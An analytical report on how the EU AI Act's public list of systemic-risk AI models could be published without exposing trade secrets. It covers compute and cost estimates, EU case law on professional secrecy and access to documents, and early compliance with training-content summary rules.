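A rival could learn more about what a developer spent than about how it designed the model. The guidelines also give a formula that calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by how long they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. The annex assumes a share of 50% and a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. On those assumptions, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 21 million chip-hours, while Meta reported about 31 million.

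The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives 1.9 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. This estimate and the one for Llama are both about a third too low, but they are much closer than most of the size estimates in the table. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek used in its own accounts, the Llama run would have cost roughly $43 million based on the estimated chip-hours and $62 million based on the chip-hours Meta reported. Either figure might help a competitor plan its own budget.

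A rival would not learn how many chips the company had or how long they ran, since the formula uses only the product of the two. It might also misjudge the cost of training, because the guidelines count every operation equally, even though chips perform low-precision operations faster. The total also leaves out failed experiments and safety tests, so the rival could estimate roughly what one model cost, but not what the research programme behind it cost.

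A compute figure reveals the most when compared with public test results. If two models perform equally well and one took a fifth of the compute, its developer has probably found better methods or better data. Rivals would not know what these were, but they would know there was something to look for. Investors also seem to care about training costs. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, amid alarm at how cheaply DeepSeek had trained its models. But DeepSeek had published its cost estimate a month earlier, so the figure alone can't explain the drop, and the company that lost value was not the one that disclosed the figure.

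A band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would reveal much less. Cost could vary tenfold within it, and a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have anywhere from about 290 billion to 910 billion parameters.

### Adding parameters and data

The third level would remove most of the guesswork. For a dense model, any two of compute, parameters and amount of data are enough to estimate the other, so the Commission could not publish compute and parameters while keeping the amount of data secret.

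Parameter counts matter commercially because they affect what a company pays to serve its customers. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a rival who knew the active parameter count could estimate the computing cost of an answer. By comparing that cost with the public price, the rival could then estimate the company's profit margin and how far it could cut prices. The ratio of training tokens to parameters would show how the developer had balanced the cost of training the model against the cost of running it, a balance it may have found through expensive experiments.

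A company that sells access only through its own servers has more to lose from this than Meta or DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. The uses proposed for the list don't require either number. Firms that modify a model need to know how much compute was used to train it, and researchers looking for models to test need only the names.

### Before, at or after release

A provider may have to notify the Commission before a large training run begins. Meta used 31 million chip-hours on 16,000 chips, which would take about 80 days without interruption, and safety testing and further training would follow. If the Commission had updated the list when it was notified, the list could have revealed the model three months or more before its launch. If the entry had included a compute figure, a rival could also have estimated when the run would end.

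The public would gain little from such an early entry. The model might not have a name yet, nobody could buy it, and the company might abandon it if training went badly. The exception is a model that causes harm inside the laboratory, as some did in 2026. To cover such cases, the Commission could publish a total, such as "four notified models not yet on the market", which would show legislators that notifications were arriving without identifying the developers. With so few developers, even a total would prompt some guessing about which ones had notified.

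The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model also gives a reason to wait. The definition, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a strict reading, the list does not yet cover a model in training. Under the guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and the Commission expects providers to manage its risks from then on. A provider could reasonably accept early notification and still object to an early listing.

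Listing a model on release avoids most of this harm, since the company has announced it by then. The main difficulty is that the date a model legally enters the EU market may not match its launch. According to the European Commission's FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a service to people in the EU or affects their rights. A company might run an unannounced model behind its customer service for months, and a list that strictly followed the legal definition would reveal it. A model might also launch first in the United States and so be public well before the EU date.

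The effect of a fixed delay depends on when it starts. Six months from notification might end before one model's launch and long after another's, so it would not reliably protect either company. Six months from release would protect an exact compute figure while it is most useful to competitors, but there is no reason to delay the name, which is already public. Delaying the name would also mean that customers had to choose a model without knowing its status, and a newer version might have replaced it by the time the entry appeared. If the Commission wants to publish exact figures, it could list the name at launch and add the compute later.

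### Contested and successful challenges

A provider that contests its model's classification must still meet the extra duties while the European Commission decides. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the Commission may consider information the provider sends after its notification. If the Commission left contested models off the list, any provider could keep its model off for months by filing weak arguments.

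Marking the entry "contested" could also let the company's customers infer that the company had probably told the regulator its model was less capable than the leading models, when its sales staff may have told them the opposite. Some would say customers deserve to know this, but the mark might also discourage a company with a good case from making it. An ordinary entry would avoid this problem and be accurate, because the model is legally in the class until the Commission decides otherwise.

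If a provider's challenge succeeded after its model was listed, readers would notice the removal and probably conclude that the Commission thought the model fell short of the leading ones. Listing models at release would make this less common, because a provider that notifies the Commission before training gives it months to decide before the launch. If the challenge succeeded in that time, the model would never appear on the list.

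The European Commission can reverse its decision to accept a provider's argument if the facts change or if the provider's information proves to be substantially incomplete or misleading. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria. A model could therefore leave the list and return, and without a short explanation, readers might think a new training run caused its return.

### Designated models

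The Commission might designate a model that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the list gave only names, many readers would wrongly assume that the model had crossed that threshold. A compute figure would correct them, but it would also show that the company had matched the leaders with less computation, which its rivals would want to know. The Commission might not even have the figure, because a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify unless the Commission designates its model. For these models, the entry could record that the Commission designated them and omit the compute figure.

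The word "designated" covers both models that meet the Annex XIII criteria, whose providers have done nothing wrong, and models whose providers broke the law by failing to notify. Using one label for both would damage the reputations of compliant providers and protect those of providers that broke the law. The entries should distinguish the two, ideally after any provider listed as failing to notify has had a chance to reply.

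### Versions of the same model

Entries for successive versions may be the hardest to write without revealing non-public information, because all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run count as the same model. The European Commission notes that outsiders may need "non-public technical details about the training process" to tell whether a release is a new model.

Grouping product names under one entry would therefore disclose some of those details. If a company's spring and autumn releases shared an entry, competitors would learn that the autumn release's improvement came from later training rather than a new pre-training run. If the releases had separate entries, competitors would learn that the company had done a second large pre-training run. This information could be more useful to a rival than a compute band, and even a list of names alone would reveal it.

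The Commission could instead list each product name separately, without showing which names cover the same model. Customers would find the name they were looking for, and rivals would learn less. But researchers could not tell how many legally distinct models there were, which is one thing they want from the list.

If the list gave exact compute figures, rivals could also work out how much compute a company had used to improve a model between releases. Later training adds to a model's cumulative total, so an entry that the Commission kept up to date might rise from 3.8 to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

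Some new products might not appear on the list for a while, because the European Commission accepts that the grace period for older models may cover a version released now if it comes from the same pre-training run. Customers could wrongly assume that a 2026 product missing from the list was less capable than an older one on it.

Under the guidelines, if a firm modifies a systemic-risk model so heavily that the firm becomes a provider itself, the modified model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model too. Its entry on the list need not identify the original model's developer, which the public might not already know.

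### What would settle the question of harm

On present evidence, the Commission could name a released model with almost no harm to its provider, provided the entry did not reveal which versions shared a training run. Adding a broad range for training compute would do little more harm. Publishing the exact compute figure at launch would probably do some, by revealing the cost of the run and perhaps the company's efficiency. Parameter and data counts would be more harmful. Listing a model before it was announced could do the most harm, because rivals would have time to respond before the launch.

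These are judgements about incentives, and past disclosures provide little evidence to test them. In April 2022 Google published the parameters, training tokens and compute of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, without releasing the model. No obvious damage followed, but the market for such models was tiny then, and Google left the same numbers out of its report on PaLM 2 a year later.

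The AI Office could test part of the claim. It receives compute figures in notifications and can ask providers for parameter and token counts. It could give independent analysts the public information about several released models, have them estimate each model's size, data and cost, and then have them repeat the estimates with the compute figure. If the estimates barely improved, companies would have a weak case for keeping the exact figure secret. A large improvement would be a good reason to publish only a band. The analysts would need to promise confidentiality, and the Office would have to trust the providers' numbers or check them. The open letter described by Uuk asked the EU to build the capacity for such checks.

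The Commission has organised similar work before. Its Joint Research Centre (2025) brought together experts from around the world between September 2024 and June 2025, and their six reports cover subjects such as compute thresholds and how to categorise models. A smaller group could run the test in a few weeks.

To show that a competitor could profit from better estimates, companies would have to give the AI Office particular examples, in confidence if necessary, such as a rival bringing forward a launch or cutting a price after learning a model's size. They could also show how long before a launch competitors usually find out about a new model without a public listing. If rivals typically hear of it only days in advance, the case for waiting until release to list it is very strong. If they know months ahead from suppliers and former staff, an earlier listing would do less harm than companies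 fear.

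## Which notified facts are trade secrets, and who decides

A provider that could show such harm would still have to meet a legal test to insist on secrecy. EU law has a narrow test for trade secrets and a wider one for professional secrecy, the duty of EU officials not to disclose confidential information they receive in their work. The courts developed the wider test in cartel disputes, so how it applies to AI models is largely inference.

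### The definition of a trade secret

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions in Article 2. Information must meet all of them:

- it is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
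- the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Whether a notified fact is secret would depend on what AI developers and specialists know or can find out, not the general public. If any of them could work out a figure from a published paper, it is not secret, even if most customers have never heard of it. A combination of facts can be secret even when its parts are not, so a provider might claim protection for the link between a well-known product and its place in the systemic-risk class.

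The value condition is fairly easy to meet. According to the directive's preamble, potential value is enough, and information normally has value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's finances, strategic position or ability to compete. Trivial information does not qualify. The third condition depends on how the company behaves. If its chief scientist disclosed a model's training compute in a conference talk, the company could hardly claim that figure as a trade secret.

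Competitors may also discover a secret independently, or learn it by studying and testing a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a valid contract forbids this. If outsiders worked out a model's size that way and published it, the provider could lose the secret without anyone breaking the law.

Article 5 lists four cases in which a court must dismiss a trade-secret claim. They cover disclosures that:

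- exercise freedom of expression and information, including press freedom;
- reveal misconduct or illegal activity, if the person acted to protect the general public interest;
- workers make to their representatives, if the representatives need the information for their work;
- protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

An engineer who told a newspaper that her employer had illegally failed to notify the Commission of a model could rely on the second case, and the newspaper could rely on the first. Both are defences for people who have disclosed information, and neither entitles the newspaper to a copy of anyone's notification.

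The directive also does not affect EU rules that require or allow EU institutions to disclose information that businesses have submitted, and its preamble gives the EU's law on access to documents as an example. A provider therefore cannot rely on the directive alone to stop the Commission from publishing the list. But the rules are circular, because the directive does not override duties to publish, while the duty in Article 52(6) is without prejudice to trade secrets. The preamble adds that the directive does not release authorities from their own duties of confidentiality. For the list, the directive mainly defines what a trade secret is, and the limits on what the Commission may publish come from the AI Act and professional secrecy.

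### The test for professional secrecy

Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty forbids officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave office. It specifically mentions "information about undertakings, their business relations or their cost components". The mention of cost components helps providers who want to keep their training compute confidential, because a rival can use that figure to estimate the cost of a training run.

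The treaty does not define professional secrecy any further, so the courts had to. In 2002 the Commission fined eight Austrian banks for fixing interest rates, and one of them tried to stop it from publishing the decision. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2003), the president of the Court of First Instance refused an emergency suspension for lack of urgency. The court, now called the General Court, ruled in its 2006 judgment in the same case that professional secrecy covers information only if few people know it, its disclosure could seriously harm the person who supplied it or someone else, and the interests at risk objectively deserve protection.

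This test is wider than the definition of a trade secret because the information need not have commercial value. For example, officials must protect an informant's name even though it is not a trade secret. In 1985 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held the Commission liable for half of the damage suffered by Stanley Adams, a former executive of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had given the company documents that helped it identify Adams as an informant. A case like this may help explain why officials are cautious about what they publish.

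The third condition limits secrecy the most. In *Akzo Nobel and Others v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2015), members of a hydrogen peroxide cartel objected to a fuller public version of the decision fining them. They had volunteered much of the information in the hope of lighter fines. The court accepted that publication could seriously harm them by helping their victims sue, but held that a fined company's interest in hiding the details of its offence does not, in principle, deserve particular protection. It also held that EU institutions may generally publish their own decisions unless the law prevents it, and that a company claiming confidentiality must prove its claim.

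A company that the Commission has not held liable has more protection. In *Pergan* (2007), the same court ruled that the Commission could not publish passages suggesting that a company had taken part in a cartel when the decision did not find it liable. The company had no way to challenge those passages in court. The ruling matters for an entry that gives both the date a model met the condition for classification and the date it was listed. If readers took a long gap between the two as proof of late notification, the provider could object that the Commission had never found that it notified late.

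Secrets also lose protection with age. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), another case from the hydrogen peroxide cartel, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that secret information more than five years old must normally count as historical. Such information stays protected only if the company shows that it is still an essential part of the company's own commercial position or someone else's. The Commission has also used age as an argument in access disputes. According to a judgment of the same court, the Commission refused to release documents about NCHZ, a bankrupt chemical producer, and pointed out that few people knew their contents and that they were less than five years old.

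OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the compute figure will be five years old in August 2027, which is a long time in AI. By then it would be hard to argue that the figure was still essential to OpenAI's business. That argument might be easier to make for a data-filtering method from the same period if the company still used it.

### The tests applied to a notification

The table gives the most likely answer for each fact. "Settled" means the answer follows directly from the legal tests, and "inference" means a court could reasonably disagree.

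| Notified fact | Likely answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Not secret once the model is on sale; confidential before it is announced | Settled for models on sale; strong inference for others |
| Provider's name | Not secret once the model is on sale under that name | Settled |
| Fact of notification | Not secret if the model is on sale and in the class | Inference |
| Exact compute figure | Confidential for a recent model if the provider has kept it secret | Inference |
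| Estimation method | Standard formulas are public; the numbers put into them are usually confidential | Settled for the formulas; inference for the numbers |
| Data sources | Not secret if already published; the rest depends on the item | Settled for published sources; inference for the rest |
| Arguments against classification | Technical evidence is mostly confidential; the Commission's conclusion mostly is not | Inference |

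The name of a model on sale fails the first condition of both tests because everyone in the industry knows it. An unannounced name should pass both tests, at least until launch, because rivals could use it and the company has a legitimate interest in choosing when to announce it. The provider's name raises little difficulty unless the company has modified someone else's model. In that case, an entry naming both firms might reveal a business relationship, which Article 339 expressly protects.

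Whether the fact of notification is a trade secret is less simple. Few people may know that a provider has notified the Commission of a particular model, but if the model is on sale and in the class, its provider would struggle to show that listing it would cause serious harm. Legislators also decided that the public should know which models are in the class. In *Akzo Nobel* the judges refused to let a general presumption of secrecy limit what the Commission could publish, because that would have made the duty to publish meaningless. The same reasoning should apply to Article 52(6). It would not extend to a model whose provider notified the Commission and then persuaded it to take the model out of the class. The list does not cover such a model, so the case for naming it is weaker.

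Whether the compute figure is a trade secret depends largely on what the provider has already disclosed. A company that has published the parameter and token counts of a dense model has little left to protect. One that has kept both counts and the compute figure secret probably meets the first condition. To meet the second, it would need to explain how a rival could use the figure. Microsoft's unexplained remark that compute could be highly sensitive would not be enough. Competing on cost is a legitimate interest, but the courts weigh it against the public's interest in openness. A judge might well protect the exact figure but allow a broad range to be published.

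The Commission's guidelines contain the usual formulas, so a provider cannot claim that they are secret. It could claim secrecy for the number of chips it used, how long they ran and how efficiently they worked, because these figures describe its business in detail.

A provider may describe its data sources when it contests its classification. The terms of a licence with a newspaper publisher would probably be confidential as part of a business relationship. If the Commission had fined a company for breaking copyright rules, *Akzo Nobel* suggests that the company could not keep the details secret merely to avoid lawsuits. If there had been no finding of infringement, *Pergan* suggests that the details could stay confidential.

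In the closest parallel to a contested classification, the General Court allowed the European Medicines Agency to withhold technical data about BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine because competitors could have used it to save scientific, human and economic resources. According to Mondaq's *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request*, the court held that submitting data to a regulator does not put it in the public domain, even when it concerns a product's quality. An AI provider could make a similar argument about its model's architecture or unpublished test results.

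The Commission's decision on those arguments is different because the Commission writes it. The General Court has ruled that the Commission may publish more of a decision than the law requires if it respects professional secrecy. That ruling concerned a law that already required some publication, but the court based it partly on a general principle of openness. It therefore weakens the objection that a public note of models released from the class would go beyond Article 52(6). Such a note could give the Commission's main reason and leave out the benchmark scores.

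### How the Commission handles claims in proceedings that may end in fines

The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 sets out a procedure for confidentiality claims in proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission can ask anyone who has supplied documents to mark what is confidential and say from whom it should be kept. It can then set a deadline for the company to justify each claim, document by document or passage by passage, supply a non-confidential version with the secrets clearly blacked out, and briefly describe each deleted item. A provider might delete a number and describe it as "chips used in the main training run". If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential.

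The Commission may reject a confidentiality claim because the information is not confidential or there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision setting a date for disclosure, at least one week after it notifies the company. That leaves very little time to ask a court for a suspension.

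CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to extend the first week for large numbers of documents or complex issues. The final regulation allows extensions of time limits "set by the Commission", but the regulation itself sets this limit, so it is doubtful whether the power applies. A company with hundreds of disputed passages would be wise to prepare its objections before the letter arrives.

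The regulation does not provide for an independent person within the Commission to settle these disputes, whereas cartel cases have a hearing officer. In *Evonik Degussa* the Court of Justice held that the hearing officer must consider any objection based on EU rules that protect confidentiality, including a company's legitimate expectation that the Commission would keep its word. Under the AI rules, the Commission itself investigates the company, decides what is secret and chooses what to disclose, so the first independent ruling would come from the General Court.

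The accused company has its own right to see the evidence once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. The company receives redacted copies. A few outside advisers can see the full documents, but the Commission may require them to read some of these on its premises. The advisers have one week to ask for a non-confidential version to show their client, and the Commission may grant this only exceptionally, if the company cannot properly defend itself without it.

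In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, if the probable harm to the firm that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. The advisers may use what they read only in those proceedings or related ones. Giving them a secret does not make it public. In *Akzo Nobel* the Commission argued that the other cartel members had already seen the file, but the court replied that only a limited number of people knew its contents.

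### What governs notifications and the list

This procedure does not apply directly to an ordinary notification. Article 9 covers documents that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened with a view to a fine, and a notification normally arrives long before any such proceedings open, if they ever do. The Commission adopted the regulation under its powers to set rules for evaluations and fines, which may explain why the regulation leaves out notifications.

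Notifications fall under Article 78 of the AI Act and Article 339 of the treaty, and the list has its own confidentiality proviso. These rules protect confidential information but set no deadline for a provider to mark its secrets and no penalty for claiming too much. A provider could mark every page "confidential", and the Commission would have to work out which claims were valid.

The Commission could avoid much of this work by asking for a one-page public version with each notification. The page would give the model's name, the provider, the expected release date and perhaps a compute range. The provider would have to explain any objection to publishing these details. Article 52 does not seem to prevent the Commission from asking for this page, but the Commission might not be able to require it without a further rule.

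If the Commission and a provider disagreed, older case law would supply some of the missing rules. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Commission had given a complainant documents that a company considered secret. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have given the company a chance to go to court. By the same logic, the Commission should warn a provider before publishing a disputed compute figure, though a warning would matter little for the name of a model already on sale.

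A provider that went to court would probably ask for an immediate suspension, because winning later could not make the figure secret again. The 2024 order in Amazon's case shows how judges weigh such a request. The DSA Observatory's *An early win for the transparency measures of the DSA* (2024) explains that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let users opt out of recommender systems and to put information about their advertising in a repository. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, and the General Court's president suspended the repository duty while the case continued.

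The Commission appealed, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). The judge found that Amazon's concerns about privacy and its freedom to do business were not irrelevant, according to Digital Watch's *Court order requires Amazon to publicly disclose advertising data under DSA*. The judge also accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. But a suspension could have delayed the law's aims by several years, and the judge ruled against Amazon after balancing all the interests, according to LNB News' *Court of Justice rejects order to suspend Amazon's VLOP obligation* (2024). The General Court dismissed Amazon's main case in November 2025.

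The order in Amazon's case helps the Commission, but it concerned the Digital Services Act, which specifies what an advertising repository must contain. Legislators had therefore already decided that platforms must disclose those facts. Because the AI Act does not specify what an entry in the list must contain, a provider could argue that legislators never chose to make compute figures public and, unlike in Amazon's case, expressly protected trade secrets.

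Companies sometimes win such cases. In 2013 the Court of Justice's vice-president upheld a suspension that stopped the Commission from publishing details about the customers and prices of Pilkington, a glassmaker fined for taking part in a cartel. A judge would be unlikely to suspend publication of a list of names that customers already know, but might well suspend publication of exact compute figures until the court had decided the case.

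### How an outsider could ask for the information

EU citizens, EU residents and organisations based in the EU can request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access law, without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider. After a second refusal, the requester can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the General Court.

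A narrow request would have the best chance. The law covers only existing documents, so the Commission does not have to write a list to answer a request. But the AI Office probably has a record of the providers it asked about systemic risk in August 2026. A requester could ask for the names of systemic-risk models already on sale and invite the Commission to redact everything else. The law requires partial access if the Commission can separate the confidential parts from the rest.

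The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse access while a decision is pending, if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. A provider's unresolved challenge to its classification might count as a pending decision. These exceptions apply only as long as the document's contents justify them.

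The threat to commercial interests must be foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. This standard was at issue in the General Court of the European Union's *Auken and Others v Commission* (2024). Members of the European Parliament had asked for the Commission's contracts for Covid-19 vaccines and received heavily redacted copies. The court partly annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose the rest. Tilly Metz, one of the applicants, said the judgment confirmed that the Commission must give solid reasons for using this exception, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission criticised for insufficient publication of information on contracts*. The Commission appealed, so the 2024 judgment may not be final. An Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave an opinion in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Auken* (2026).

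If the standard survives, the Commission would have to explain how publishing the name of a model on sale could hurt its provider, not just state that a list of AI models is commercially sensitive. It could much more easily explain the harm from publishing a description of the training method.

#### Presumptions that cover a whole file

The Court of First Instance held in *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Commission* (2005) that the Commission must normally examine each requested document. An Austrian consumer association had asked for the file on the same banking cartel that gave rise to *Bank Austria*. The Commission rejected the whole request because the file was so large, and the court annulled that refusal.

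Later judgments made refusals easier by allowing the Commission to presume that some whole categories of documents are confidential, without examining each one. It may do this where the law on a procedure already has strict rules for handling the information, as in cartel investigations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-249/23 P* (2024), about how France and Denmark enforced fishing rules, also concerned a general presumption of confidentiality. A requester can try to show that the presumption doesn't cover a particular document or that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, but this is difficult without having seen the document.

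The AI Office's files on possible fines seem likely to fall under such a presumption, because the July 2026 regulation strictly controls who may see them. It is less certain that notifications do, since Article 78 protects confidential information but sets up no similar procedure. Even a presumption covering notifications would not justify leaving the list unpublished, because in *Evonik Degussa* the Court of Justice refused to apply the rules on access requests to decisions that the Commission itself has to publish.

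#### When the public interest prevails

Requesters rarely win by relying on the public interest alone. Patrick Breyer, a German digital-rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the agency that managed EU research funding for documents about iBorderCtrl. As De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains, this EU-funded project aimed to test new technologies for border checks, including an AI system meant to detect whether travellers were lying. The agency released some documents, and the General Court found that it had not properly examined others. But in September 2023 the Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal for the rest. The judges accepted that people had an interest in debating such technology, but thought the project's published results could serve that debate.

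Someone requesting information about systemic-risk models would have a stronger argument in one respect than someone asking about iBorderCtrl, which was research, because these models are on sale. The Commission could still reply that the public already has training-content summaries and companies' own safety reports. That reply would be weaker against a request for the models' names, because none of those documents shows which models the Commission considers to have systemic risk.

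A case about toy safety may be more useful to requesters. Two non-profit organisations had asked for technical standards that manufacturers use to show that they comply with EU law. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned a judgment that had allowed the Commission to refuse, as Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public* reported. The court found an overriding public interest because the standards form part of EU law and people must be able to know the law that applies to them. Although a list of models is not a law, a firm that modifies a model could argue that the same principle should apply, because it may need the original model's classification to work out its own legal duties.

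#### The Ombudsman, the courts and Parliament

Complaining to the Ombudsman takes longer than a phone call but costs much less than a lawsuit. The office can inspect the disputed documents and recommend their release, though the Commission need not comply. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request* concerns a complaint that has much in common with a contested classification. A company had applied for its mining project to receive "Strategic Project" status under an EU law on raw materials. The Commission refused to release the application and its own assessment, partly because the project had not received that status. The complainant argued that the public interest should prevail because the documents probably contained important environmental information.

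A provider whose model the Commission had released from the systemic-risk class could use the Commission's argument to say that a company outside the special regime should not have its papers published as if it were inside. That is a good reason to withhold the papers, but a weaker one for withholding a short statement of the outcome.

Forcing the Commission to publish the list would require an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the treaty, because none of these access routes can do so. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not responded properly within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue. A private company or campaign group would struggle to meet the narrow conditions for private claimants, because the Commission would publish the list for everyone rather than address it to anyone in particular.

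Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to set criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by a legal deadline. The first list of AI models has no similar deadline, so a claimant would have to show that the Commission had taken an unreasonably long time.

Members of Parliament could also put a written question to the Commission, which takes very little effort. They might ask how many notifications the AI Office has received, how many challenges it has accepted and when it plans to publish the list. The Commission could answer all three without naming any company, so it would find it hard to refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.

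## What outsiders have learned from the information firms publish

Until the Commission publishes its list, outsiders rely on what developers disclose about their models and estimate the rest. Their results give some evidence of whether public information changes how companies behave. The best-documented case is the training-content summary, a description of a model's training data that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish.

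### What a training-content summary contains

Providers must write the public summary of a model's training content on a template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish took effect. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, and applies to open-source models too. Providers must publish the summary when the model reaches the EU market, or by August 2027 if the model was there before 2 August 2025. Those that keep training a model on new data must normally update the summary every six months.

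The template protects trade secrets partly by accepting very rough answers. Providers report the amount of training text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, falls in the same range as a model trained on 36 trillion. Even a rival that knew a model's exact training compute would learn little from the answer. By the C ≈ 6ND formula, a dense model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on more than 10 trillion tokens could have any number of parameters up to about 630 billion.

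The template asks for more detail about public sources than private ones.

| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
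| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; some information about any others |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The European Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rights holders have signed the contracts themselves. This reasoning makes sense for a newspaper that sold its archive, but less for a novelist whose publisher made the deal.

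Companies don't have to state in the template how much of their training data came from each source, so a company that licensed one small archive gives the same answer as one that licensed nearly all its data. If a website is missing from the domain list, its owner can ask the company whether it scraped the site, but the company does not have to reply. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template properly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

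Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own template with the Mozilla Foundation, thought the Commission had conceded too much. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso objected particularly to the rule on domains. Open Future had wanted separate lists for text, images and video, but the official template asks for a single list of the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities". Warso feared that text-heavy sites would crowd out important sources of images. If a company measured content by file size, video sites might crowd out text instead. The template doesn't define "representative", so the provider can choose the measure that reveals least.

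### The first eight months

The largest developers ignored the template at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models had come out since August without proper summaries. The companies had included only a short passage about training data in their other documentation. OpenAI wrote a single sentence, listing its sources as the public internet, partners, and users and human trainers.

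All three companies had signed the Code of Practice, and Open Future argued that signing committed them to publishing summaries. But the European Commission says that the Code covers other obligations and that the template is the only guidance on summaries. The missing summaries therefore looked like breaches of the AI Act itself, and they are weak evidence of whether companies follow the Code.

Open Future suggested that the companies were delaying because the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026. It also suspected that they did not want to admit how similar their training data was. If every large developer had scraped much the same public websites, proper summaries would show nearly identical lists of domains and reveal no real trade secrets, which would weaken one of the developers' arguments for secrecy. Nobody can check whether the lists are that similar until several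 developers publish them.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, working with Mozilla, carried out a more systematic search in January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a search through search engines, model pages, legal pages and technical reports. The researchers found no training-content summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they found summaries for four smaller models and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral had not replied.

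The template was new and sometimes vague, but small teams had managed to fill it in. Some did so before they had to. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 and Hugging Face released SmolLM3 in July 2025, so neither model's summary was due until August 2027.

In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary of their training data, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Later that month, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) counted only four providers with summaries, all for small or open-source models.

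### How the researchers grade a summary

The researchers' method splits the template into 242 small questions, with separate questions for details such as the provider's name and contact information. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. The evaluator then averages the results into two percentages and converts each into a letter grade. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers how easily people can find, open and understand the information.

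In January the best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%, and it left out the section on user data. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

A company can get a poor grade without breaking the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more. They leave out questions that don't apply, which helps companies with simple training data. Bria, an image-model company that says it uses only licensed data, scored well partly because the template has few questions about such data.

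The grades also depend on judgement. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. Two people scoring separately would have shown how much the grades depend on the evaluator. No outsider can fully check whether a summary is correct, because only the company knows what it trained on, so a false summary could still get an A if it were clear and complete.

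### What the researchers found once enforcement began

The number of summaries rose sharply around the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, and again during the autumn. The last row comes from AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, as it stood after adding OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Summaries found | Graded | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5, including the Phi-4 document | 5 | No count |
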